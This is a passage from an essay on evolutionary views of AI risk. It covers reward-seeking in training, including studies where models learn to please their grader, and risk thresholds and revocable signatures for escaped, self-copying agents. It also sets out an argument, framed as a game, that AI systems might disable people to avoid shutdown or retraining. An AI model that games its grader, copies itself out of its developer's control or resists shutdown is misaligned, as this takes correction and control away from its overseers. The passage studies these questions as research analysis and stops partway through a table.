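A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each training task has its own trick that earns a high reward, and reward-seeking earns the same reward on every task. At first, the model uses the right trick 100 times as often as reward-seeking. Each round of training on a task increases the weight of every approach that works on it by 10 percent. Training lasts 80 rounds, divided equally among the tasks.

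| Number of tasks | Rounds that strengthen each trick | Rounds that strengthen reward-seeking | Final ratio of trick to reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | about 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | about 1 to 3 |

A developer who adds tasks to make a model more useful may therefore also make it more attentive to its grader. But varied training would also strengthen a habit of honesty if honesty earned rewards on every task. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are investigating whether good behaviour carries over to situations outside the training. They rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic situations from health, science and education.

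Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to do the task well may act identically during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

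To tell the two motives apart, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Apollo Research also reports that a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percent on average, compared with 33 percent for the unmodified model.

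The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was one person's course project, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or its training.

These results partly counter the view of Boudry and Friederich, who saw no reason to expect a bad trait to build up gradually without designers responding. A trait can build up over the many small updates of one training run, long before anyone decides whether to release the model. But developers can save and test versions of the model during training, as Højmark and colleagues did, so they have a chance to respond that doesn't exist in wild evolution.

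A reward-seeker may want a high score without caring about its own survival, so it is not yet selfish in the sense that worries Hendrycks's critics. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider range of possible motives, including a wish to be deployed whatever the reward. A system with that wish would in effect want people to copy it. The o3 experiments tested loyalty to a grader, so they are not evidence that any current system has this motive.

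### Measuring the move from breeder to ecosystem

If the danger begins when people lose control of the copying, regulators need a way to tell how close a system is to that point. Rana and Singh (2026) argue this in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, part of the same PNAS discussion. They consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to enforce without measurable thresholds, and they propose assessing five properties of an AI agent together with its software and surroundings.

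| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| **Replication** | The agent can create new instances of itself |
| **Heredity** | Prompts, memories, tools, code or model changes persist |
| **Variation** | The agent can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself |
| **Selection** | Rewards, benchmarks, sales or evasion of controls decide what survives |
| **Access** | The agent can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

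They give the example of Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. The system can combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model. Such an agent varies and keeps its changes. It would become part of an evolving population if it also made copies that inherited the changes and competed with one another.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of everything an agent can pass on, including its prompts, memories and model merges. They would also make release depend on requirements such as bans on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves unsupervised, and shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Most of these are rules that a developer either meets or breaks, but Rana and Singh don't specify how much variation or heredity is too much. That matters because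 an ordinary commercial agent with a memory, self-written tools and internet access could already have several of the five properties.

The proposal also requires developers to give each variant of an agent a digital signature that they can revoke. This would make escaped systems easier to recognise, because a running copy without a valid signature would show that a person or an AI had copied the agent outside the developer's control.

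## How dependence on people could reward machines that help them

People can withdraw support from an agent that has already escaped by revoking its signature. They can also use their support as a reward, by repairing and funding the systems that help them ahead of the others. In a model published in November 2026, Lo and Zhao work out when this would lead competition among AI systems to favour helping people. The machines do not have to care about people or know that people are rewarding them. Butler expected machines to be kind because they depend on people. In the model, dependence has this effect only if people accurately direct their support to the machines that help them, and both the dependence and the accuracy can disappear.

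### What the model assumes

The model counts AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Time passes in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting three months to a year. An instance's "offspring" are the instances its resources pay for in the next cycle.

In a normal cycle, an instance that uses all its resources to replicate leaves *m* offspring. An instance that provides a service to people, such as public health work, uses a fraction *c* of its resources on that service and leaves *m*(1 − *c*) offspring. A lineage's aligned share is the fraction of its instances that help people in this way, and the lineage passes this share on to the next cycle.

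With probability *p* in each cycle, a shock hits every instance of a lineage at once. The cause might be a fault in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, instances continue only if they are restored. People restore a helpful instance with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and a self-serving one with probability 1 − *s*, so at an accuracy of one half they choose at random. Each instance they restore leaves *h*_H offspring. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, which adds *h*_A offspring per instance.

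| | Average offspring in a normal cycle | Average offspring after a shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Instance that helps people** | *m*(1 − *c*) | *s* × *h*_H + *h*_A |
| **Instance that serves itself** | *m* | (1 − *s*) × *h*_H + *h*_A |

### Why benefits for everyone do not favour helpers

Suppose helpful machines make people healthier and richer, so people can afford to repair twice as many machines. This doubles *h*_H for every lineage. If people choose at random which instances to restore, the two entries in the last column are equal however large *h*_H becomes, and the helpful instance still leaves fewer offspring in normal cycles.

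Butler's reasoning leaves out the disadvantage of helping. If helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 10 percent per normal cycle, a lineage that always helps will be about 12 percent the size of a self-serving rival after 20 such cycles, even if both start at the same size.

### Helping as insurance

Now suppose that people restore only the instances that helped them and that no lineage can restore itself. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock destroys it. A lineage in which every instance helps survives the shock intact but grows much more slowly in normal cycles. A lineage that mixes the two behaviours can do better than either.

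The table shows lineages that start at the same size and go through 50 cycles with one shock, when helping causes a 10 percent loss. Final sizes are percentages of the size a lineage would have reached if it had lost nothing by helping and people had fully restored it after the shock.

| Aligned share | Final size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 7.4% |
| 40% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 0.6% |

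The lineage with an aligned share of 20 percent ends up about 13 times as large as the one that always helps. Its helpful instances are a small disadvantage in every normal cycle but an advantage after a shock.

The best share follows from the way growth compounds. Because each cycle multiplies the size of the lineage, the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth. Apart from terms that are the same for every lineage, this average is

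*p* × ln *f* + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *c* × *f*)

where *f* is the aligned share. A slightly higher *f* adds *p*/*f* through better survival after shocks and subtracts (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *c* × *f*) through slower growth in normal cycles. The two are equal when *f* = *p*/*c*. With one shock in 50 cycles, *p* is 0.02, so the best share is 0.02/0.10, or 20 percent.

### The favoured aligned share

People make mistakes, and lineages may have some ability to recover alone. Let *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 when people choose at random and 1 when they never make a mistake. If people offer only restoration, with no rewards in normal cycles, Lo and Zhao find that competition favours

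aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/*r*

Competition favours no helping if the result is below zero, and helping all the time if it is above one. Lo and Zhao call the three terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance. Leakage is the value lost when people restore self-serving instances by mistake, which protects those instances even though they didn't help. Substitution is the value lost when a lineage can restore itself.

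The table shows the favoured share when *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.10. The columns give the lineage's own restoration capacity as a percentage of human capacity.

| Targeting accuracy | Own capacity 0% | Own capacity 5% | Own capacity 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| **95%** | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| **90%** | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| **85%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Helping can disappear when machines are only about a fifth as good at restoring themselves as people are at restoring them. Even if people never make a mistake, the favoured share reaches zero once *h*_A/*h*_H equals *p*/((1 − *p*)*c*), which is about 0.20 here.

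There is also a minimum accuracy. For a lineage that cannot restore itself at all, competition favours some helping only if

*s* > ((1 − *p*)*c* + *p*)/((1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*)

which is about 0.855 here. This is harder to achieve than it may sound, because people can misjudge a system and can also fail to act on a correct judgement. If an institution classifies 90 percent of systems correctly and follows its classification 95 percent of the time, its targeting accuracy is 86 percent. The favoured aligned share is then about 1 percent.

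The example is not unusually pessimistic. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values, with shock probabilities between 0.001 and 0.05 and costs between 0.02 and 0.50. Competition favoured some helping in only 7.9 percent of them, even though the lineages could not restore themselves. With high targeting accuracy, the share rose to 48.5 percent. When the researchers instead gave the lineages a tenth of the human restoration capacity, competition favoured no helping in 95 percent of the draws. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not forecasts, especially since nobody has a record of past failures from which to estimate *p*.

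### Copies that all make the same choice

The insurance works best when a lineage can have helpful and self-serving instances at the same time. Copies of one model may not differ this much, since they have the same weights and often respond to a situation in the same way. Lo and Zhao therefore also consider the opposite extreme, in which every instance of a lineage makes the same choice in each cycle.

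A lineage of this kind cannot protect itself with a few helpful instances. Competition then favours either always helping or never helping, and the conditions for helping become much stricter. With the same shock probability and cost, and perfect targeting, helping loses once the lineage's own restoration capacity exceeds about 0.6 percent of people's, compared with 20 percent before. If the lineage cannot restore itself at all, helping wins only if people's accuracy is above 99.4 percent. Real lineages probably fall between the two extremes, so how independently copies behave may matter as much as how well people judge them.

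### How machines could stop needing people

A lineage may be able to invest in its own recovery, for example in backup computers. Helping and investing both use resources in normal cycles to improve survival after a shock, so competition favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources. With perfect targeting, an instance that spends 10 percent of its resources on helping gains *h*_H, or 10 × *h*_H per unit of resources spent.

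If a unit spent on backups provides 9 × *h*_H, competition favours helping, with an aligned share of 20 percent. At 11 × *h*_H, it favours backups, and the aligned share drops to zero. The lineage spends 2 percent of its resources on protection in both cases, but people gain nothing from it in the second. A small improvement in technology could therefore end the helping abruptly, with little earlier decline to warn people.

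Dependence can also weaken without any new technology if the number of machines grows faster than people's ability to repair them. Suppose a lineage's own capacity starts at 5 percent of what people can offer each instance, and people never make a mistake. The favoured share is then 15 percent. If the number of machines doubles while total human help stays the same, each machine can expect half as much help, and the favoured share falls to 10 percent. It reaches zero at slightly more than four times the original number of machines.

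Whether machines return to helping people depends on whether their population can keep growing without human help. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, self-serving instances leave an average of 1.5 offspring in a normal cycle and 0.5 after a shock if people don't help them. Shocks come once in 20 cycles on average, so the population keeps growing and helping people eventually disappears for good. In another simulation, only 3 instances in 10,000 would survive a shock without people. Each shock cuts the population back, human help becomes plentiful again for the survivors, and the machines return to helping people.

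This dilution occurs only if help for one machine leaves less for the others, as with replacement chips or a technician's time. But a software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, so a growing machine population does not have to weaken every form of human support.

### Judging machines as a public good

Finding out which machines deserve help takes time and money. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who judge machines before restoring them and those who restore them at random. For overall accuracy to exceed the minimum of 0.855, the judges must make up more than 71 percent of the population even if they are always right, and about 79 percent if they are right 95 percent of the time.

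Judging is a public good if everyone benefits equally from the helpful machines it encourages. Judging takes effort, and people who leave it to others get the same benefits. In the model, the share of judges then falls towards zero, and machines stop helping even if they still depend entirely on people.

Judging can survive if judges keep part of the benefit for themselves. Their advantage over other people is then

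(share of the benefit that only judges receive) × (total benefit from helpful machines) − (cost of judging)

The total benefit rises with the aligned share, which rises with the number of judges. Suppose that when everyone judges perfectly and the aligned share is 20 percent, judges privately gain twice what they give up by judging. They then break even when the aligned share is 10 percent, which requires about 83 percent of people to judge. Above that critical mass, judges do better than everyone else, so judging spreads. Below it, they do worse, so their number falls, machines help less, and judging becomes even less worthwhile. The critical mass gets smaller as AI affects people's lives more, but judging may have died out by then.

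The model treats judging as a trait that people inherit, and its human generations last 25 to 30 years. In practice, people can pay inspectors through taxes, as they do for food inspection, so most citizens do not have to judge anything themselves. The public good is then the willingness to fund the inspectors and act on their findings. Laboratory experiments give some reason for hope. In the study by Weber and colleagues, even free riders paid to punish low contributors.

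However, people may judge a system accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour. For example, customers may choose an agent because it cheats strangers for them. Helping in Lo and Zhao's sense can spread only if the people who control repairs and funding care about what a system does for everyone.

### Paying machines in normal times

People do not have to wait for a disaster to reward helpful machines. They can give them extra computing power, data or money in every cycle. If the reward is a fraction *B* of what an instance normally earns, Lo and Zhao show that competition favours helping all the time when

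*r* × *B* ≥ *c*

This condition resembles Hamilton's rule. If helping reduces an instance's earnings by 10 percent and people's accuracy is 95 percent, the reward must be at least 11 percent of the instance's normal earnings. The condition does not include *h*_A, so a large enough reward works even for machines that can restore themselves. But the reward has to grow with the machines' earnings, and people must still have something the machines can use.

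*Incentivized Symbiosis* (Chaffer, Goldston and Gemach D.A.T.A. I, 2024) proposes automating such rewards by paying both people and AI agents in digital tokens recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The paper's third author is an AI agent. Agents would earn tokens for work such as checking the accuracy of data, and people would earn them for supplying good data or useful feedback. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would make the payments. Agents and people with a good record would also receive credentials that they could not sell or give away, which would open up more valuable tasks to them.

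The credentials address a real problem, because an agent that could buy a good reputation or discard a bad one would have little reason to earn a good one. But a ledger only makes it hard to falsify a record afterwards. Someone still has to judge accurately whether the recorded work helped anyone. Some of the suggested rewards also depend only on benefit to the user. For instance, an agent that manages investments would earn tokens for increasing its client's returns, whatever happened to other people. Chaffer and colleagues call their proposal speculative and have not tested it.

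### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Their case rests on human safety and does not require AI systems to be conscious. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability that have different goals from people and can plan to achieve those goals.

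Under current law, an AI system belongs to a company, which can delete or retrain it at will. If the system's goals differ from the company's, the company gains by replacing it, and the system can achieve its goals only by preventing this. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack by permanently disabling the other. People can do this, for example, by shutting the system down or retraining it.

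| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People do not attack** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threatening the system with punishment adds little, since it already expects people to shut it down. A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the destroyed side could not sue. A promise not to switch systems off is also hard to believe, because people would have reasons to break it as the systems became more capable.

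Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could order payment if the buyer refused. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and the trades can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Property rights let the system keep what it earns, and the right to sue protects it from people who would otherwise bargain by threatening to destroy it.

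A market of this kind would solve part of the judging problem in Lo and Zhao's model. Buyers have a private reason to check that they got what they paid for, so they do not have to be public-spirited to reward good service. But the market would only encourage services that someone is willing to buy. It would not reward machines for helping people with no money, or for providing benefits so widely spread that no single buyer would pay for them.

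### Objections to bargaining with machines

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would simply require more trades, but this is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth 99.9 percent of the one before, even an endless series starting at 3 per trade is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. For trading to be better, each trade would have to be worth more than 99.94 percent of the previous one. Larger gains from each trade would relax this condition, and Salib and Goldstein say that their numbers are only illustrative. Still, patience matters much more than their account suggests, and nobody knows how patient such systems would be.

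Trade also does not eliminate the danger of war. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking brings 1,000 and trading brings nothing, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein argue that people should therefore grant the rights before the systems are dangerous, to show that they intend to trade. They cite evidence from human societies that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and Israelis whom researchers gave the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in all these cases people traded with other people, and neither side could copy itself or do without the other's labour.

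Peace through trade lasts only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to explain why people might always have something to offer. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still saves money by hiring the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI system that is better than people at everything might still hire them for its least valuable work.

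The lawyer hires help because she cannot be in two places at once, but an AI system can copy itself. It would still have a reason to hire people if it lacked the computing power for more copies. But if it lacked something people also need to live, such as energy, supporting them could cost more than their work was worth. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge both problems but reply that very capable machines might remove such shortages, for example by building fusion reactors. They do not claim that human labour is certain to keep its value.

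Rights could also make the machines more dangerous. A system with property can buy computing power, political influence or weapons. In Lo and Zhao's terms, it can also buy its own restoration after a shock and stop needing people's help. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights make little difference to systems too weak to threaten anyone or too strong to resist. They expect conflict with systems in between if those systems have no rights, so at worst, granting rights would delay the conflict until the machines were certain to win. That could be much worse than an earlier conflict that people had some chance of winning.

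Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to attach duties to the rights. A system might have to disclose how it uses its computing power, and the law could forbid it to improve its own abilities without human supervision. Fines can deter a system that owns property, because it has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would base the fines on how much a violation helped the system towards uncontrollable power, because the violation may do no immediate harm. This again depends on accurate judgement, since regulators would have to detect the violation and estimate its value to a system that may be more capable than they are.

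Companies may not want to create AI systems with rights, because a company that spends billions on training a system normally expects to keep everything the system earns. Salib discusses whether companies could still profit from such systems in AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview.

Others see property as a protection for people as well as machines. In *The case for AI property rights*, guive argues that AI systems that own property would have reason to protect the law that secures it, because a system that took people's property might be the next to lose its own. History offers mixed support. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent. As guive's argument would predict, the seizures damaged trade so badly that foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, but the damage did not stop the Inquisition.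 Machines that could reliably tell human owners from artificial ones might also believe they could take from people without endangering themselves.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, with the long-term aim of granting them rights such as owning themselves. It concedes that granting rights in response to signs of conflicting goals appears risky. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is narrower, and they think political rights for AI are probably unnecessary. They accept that rights could be hard to withdraw once AI systems had become part of everyday life, but expect people to unite against the machines if the machines did something terrifying. That is plausible after a failed attack, but less so if machines gain wealth and independence through thousands of legal contracts, none of which gives people an obvious reason to stop making them.

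## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary unit

Trade and rewards leave people and machines as separate parties, and either may gain by abandoning the other. Some evolutionary biologists have asked whether the two could instead become parts of a single unit that reproduces as a whole. Each would then have less to gain from harming the other, because they would leave descendants together or not at all. All cells with a nucleus descend from two microbes that merged in this way.

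### How two microbes became one cell

The two microbes were an archaeon and a bacterium. Either the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. At first each could reproduce without the other. Over time the bacterium lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy, while the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus. When such a cell divides today, its daughter cells receive both a nucleus and mitochondria.

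Biologists call the merging of separate evolutionary units into one a major transition in individuality. Entities that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger entity, and natural selection then acts on it as a whole. This happened when genes joined into chromosomes and when single cells joined into animals.

Selection can act on a group as a unit only if groups differ, reproduce and resemble their parent groups. The last condition is hardest to meet when the partners are unrelated, because each reproduces separately and a successful pairing may break up in the next generation. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment in which an outside rule kept the partners together. Researchers filled 60 wells with mixtures of two bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours they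 discarded 30 of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. The faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds when the researchers picked the survivors at random, but both colours persisted when they picked the communities closest to an equal mixture.

These bacteria had no tie to each other. Their communities had parents and offspring only because of the researchers' rule. Rainey calls this kind of rule a scaffold. In mathematical models, communities evolved interactions that kept their mixture stable even after the modeller removed the scaffold.

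### Copying a parent's AI for a child

Rainey argues that people and AI would need only a similar scaffold to become one evolutionary unit. A person's interactions with an AI device must affect how many children that person has, and the children must inherit those interactions in some form. Pairs of person and device must also differ, so that some leave more descendants than others. He thinks phones already meet the first condition to some extent, because they influence people's health, travel and choice of partner.

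Suppose a law requires everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a device for each child. One woman's device has learned over many years to give her advice that helps her raise a large, healthy family. Each child starts life with a copy of what it learned. Another family's device gives worse advice, so that family leaves fewer children and fewer copies. Selection then acts on the person and the program together, although the program has never copied itself or entered human DNA. At first the device depends entirely on its owner, who could manage without it, but Rainey expects continued selection to make the owner dependent too.

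A family could also hand down a hammer under the same law, and hammers affect survival too. Rainey expects dependence to develop much faster with AI because, unlike a hammer, it can learn from its owner and change its behaviour in response.

Rainey suggests that a law on inheriting AI programs would probably work best if children received a copy from only one parent, as with mitochondria, because two inherited versions could compete within the same partnership and harm the child. He also fears that a state or religious group would alter the copied programs to serve its own goals. Parents already pass on phones, apps and subscriptions, but no society has a rule that makes this inheritance reliable.

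### Three routes to a merger

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, imagine an AI system spread across the world's institutions, which learns from people and influences them but does not replicate. Eventually it might coordinate human memory and decisions, much as the nucleus coordinates a cell, while people handled reproduction and supplied energy. They acknowledge that the comparison with the cell is imperfect, because AI did not begin as an independent organism but was made by people.

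*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses that difference. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within the lineage that later merges with it. Rainey distinguishes three routes.

| Route | What reproduces | Whether a new individual could result |
|---|---|---|
| **Lasting AI infrastructure** | People only | No, because the combination has no offspring |
| **Self-replicating AI** | People and AI lineages, at first separately | Yes, if the two become reliably linked |
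| **Inherited AI** | Person and AI together, under a rule of transmission | Yes |

Rainey places current language models in the first row. Companies retrain them and keep the improvements, so the systems change and persist without having descendants. They may still influence which people have the most children, as farming did. But a child inherits its parents' genes and then uses much the same AI as everyone else, so there is no family line of human–AI combinations for selection to act on.

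By this standard, the worldwide system that Rainey and Hochberg described would not by itself form a new individual with humanity. Rainey now treats such a system as a possible scaffold. It would come closer to a transition if, for example, institutions allowed people to have children only in partnership with a particular AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he is setting out how biologists could recognise a merger, not predicting one.

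### Dependence without a merger

Edward Lee reaches a similar-sounding conclusion without any theory of inheritance. In Rorotoko in 2020, he argued that human culture and technology "may be nearing a point of obligate symbiosis", in which neither can live without the other. Symbiosis is a long and close association between different organisms. Biologists call it obligate if at least one partner cannot complete its life cycle alone, so the dependence can be one-way, as it is for many parasites.

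Biologists can measure dependence by removing one partner. Fisher, Henry and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence*, collected results for 106 partnerships between bacteria and hosts such as insects, plants and worms. The hosts' fitness, measured for instance by survival or fertility, fell by 52 percent on average when they lost bacteria that pass from parent to offspring, and by 21 percent when they lost bacteria that each generation picks up from its surroundings. This fits Rainey's expectation that inheritance and dependence increase together, although a comparison across species cannot show that one causes the other.

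The exceptions matter more for Lee's claim because they show that dependence and inheritance can occur separately. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* cannot live without the bacteria that feed it, yet every new worm has to acquire them from the sea. Aphids reliably pass on a bacterium that protects them, but in experiments they do about as well without it. Even if Lee is right that people will soon be unable to live without digital technology, they could be like the tubeworm, dependent on something they don't inherit. Most people alive today could not live without farming either, but nobody considers people and their crops a single organism.

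Dependence may grow simply because AI works well. Lo and Zhao model people who can either rely on AI or keep the ability to live without it. Keeping that ability reduces their number of children by a fraction *c*_H in normal times, but only they reproduce if the AI fails. With *p*_H as the chance of at least one such failure per human generation, selection favours

independent share = *p*_H/*c*_H

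up to a maximum of 100 percent. The table assumes that independence costs 30 percent and that 50 generations of AI pass in each human generation.

| Chance of failure per AI generation | Chance of failure per human generation | Favoured independent share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 3% |

As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people can do without it, and those who can't are poorly placed to restrict it. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a fully independent population could halve the replication of self-serving AI, while behaving well reduces an AI's replication by 20 percent. The threat of restriction therefore outweighs the loss from behaving well only if more than 40 percent of people are independent. In the second row of the table, the independent share is already too low. The assumption that only independent people have children during a failure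 is extreme, but a milder one would give people even less reason to stay independent.

### Slow generations and frequent updates

The length of human generations is a serious obstacle to Rainey's example. Suppose 1 percent of families have an AI setting that gives them 5 percent more children than other families, and their children always inherit it. The ratio of families with the setting to families without it grows by 5 percent per generation, so the setting needs about 94 generations to reach half the population. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that is roughly 2,400 to 2,800 years. If an AI generation lasts three months to a year, as in Lo and Zhao, developers would produce 25 to 120 AI generations in one human generation.

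Developers' control of the software is a greater obstacle. Companies own most of the models that people use and can update them at any time. If a child's device sometimes arrives with the company's standard settings instead of the parents', a rare setting spreads only when

1.05 × (share of children who inherit it) > 1

For the device setting to persist, more than 95 percent of children must inherit it. A company that reset one device in ten would eliminate the setting despite its advantage. How people's devices behaved would then depend on what companies chose to sell, and hardly at all on which families had more children.

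Updates could also weaken the AI's incentive to help. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled partners that already cannot live apart, with a symbiont inside each host. Selection among hosts favours helpful symbionts, while selection among the symbionts within a host favours selfish ones. When the outcome depends only on the symbionts' genes, they evolve to help if

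*α* × *N* > *β* × (2*Nm* + *K*)

Here *α* is the strength of selection for helpfulness among hosts, and *β* is the strength of selection for selfishness among symbionts. There are *N* hosts, each with *K* symbionts, and *m* is the chance in each generation that a host receives a symbiont from outside.

In a population of a million hosts with a thousand symbionts each, if symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, *m* is zero and selection favors helpfulness as long as *α* is more than a thousandth of *β*. If every host receives one outsider per generation, *α* has to be more than twice *β*. An AI that reaches a family through a company's updates resembles the outsider, since its success does not depend on that family having children. The model describes microbes with random mutations, so its numbers do not apply to software. But the same reasoning suggests that the success of an AI shared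 by everyone depends much less on any one family than the success of an inherited one would.

Lynch and colleagues conclude that many inseparable partnerships that look mutually beneficial may be stalemates or even exploitation. Biologists call a symbiosis addictive when the partners can no longer separate, even though one or both are no better off than before they met. If people became unable to live without AI, that alone would not show that AI had benefited them.

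Some researchers think human inheritance has sped up. According to a talk abstract from the KLI, an Austrian institute for research on evolution, people's main form of inheritance has shifted from genes to culture. That would answer the objection about slow generations, but it would also weaken inheritance, because people learn from friends, schools and strangers as well as their parents.

Rainey's 2026 paper offers a more plausible case, that of businesses. Businesses vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring that resemble them. If a company encoded its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit people to work with it there. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition could then favour whole lineages of such businesses. The company would have the right and a reason to copy its AI accurately,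 and it could reproduce without waiting for children to grow up.

These businesses, however, would recruit their people, and Rainey expects them to select, train and keep staff according to how well they comply with the AI's routines. A worker's children would have no special place in the next business, and a business that needed fewer workers might do better than its rivals. This kind of transition could therefore tie AI closely to companies but not to the survival of human families.

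### Whether a merger would count as human survival

Interest in a merger now extends beyond biology. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports on a working group, partly funded by Google, that met in September 2026. James Evans, one of its organisers, said the idea is a way to think of AI as something that "in some sense becomes part of us" instead of remaining a tool. The group plans to write a position paper.

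The precedents are less encouraging for the parts. Genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently. Cells in a body normally divide only within limits, and one that exceeds them can start a cancer. Rainey warns that the species that begins a transition may not end up in charge. Selection would favour whichever part coordinated the whole most effectively, so people could become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria.

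Hochberg is less troubled. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), he says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is a reason to expect the whole to last, but not a reason for its parts to want to join it. Lynch and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the partners in such mergers had more energy after joining than before. Even the mitochondrion may have started as a parasite. Still, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process to keep their agency.

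A merger could be a great success if survival only means avoiding extinction, since the mitochondrion's descendants live in almost every animal and plant. But the mitochondrion lost the power to shape its own future long ago, and people in the same position would have lost it too, so they would not have survived in any sense that requires that power.

People could become part of a larger evolutionary unit with AI and still have their own thoughts and goals. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) points out that things can reproduce as one unit without thinking as one. Shi describes five levels of integration, from the occasional use of a tool to a shared system of memory and understanding, and finds no evidence that people and AI have reached the highest. Even a navigation system that someone cannot drive without is still outside that person's mind.

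The terms of the partnership would determine whether they could act on those goals. Shi wants people to be able to reject, reinterpret or delete whatever an AI has recorded for them. In Rainey's example, the law instead obliges everyone to carry an AI and pass its contents on, because inheritance would be too unreliable if families could opt out. Under such a law, people would lose some autonomy before any merger began.

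## How short-term profit pushes developers to cut safety

People can set terms only for the AI systems that companies decide to build, and those companies compete with one another. A developer spends money and time on careful testing now, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. The developer may also lose customers to rivals that skip the tests. Developers therefore face a social dilemma of their own, in which taking precautions is cooperation and skipping them is defection.

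### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams racing to dominate an area of AI. A team that takes safety precautions pays a cost *c* in every round and needs *W* rounds to finish. A team that ignores them pays nothing and works *s* times as fast. In each round, the teams divide an income *b* from their existing products in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish also wins a prize *B*, which the teams split if they tie. But a team that always ignores precautions loses everything with probability *p*, the risk of disaster.

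The table shows a team's average earnings per round if each team sticks to one choice.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2) |

An unsafe team finishes in fewer rounds, so its prize per round is *s* times as large. A safe team never wins the prize against an unsafe rival, even if the rival suffers a disaster. In their main example, the researchers set *s* at 1.5, *b* at 4, *c* at 1, *W* at 100 and *B* at 10,000, which gives these earnings:

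| | Risk 20% | Risk 60% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
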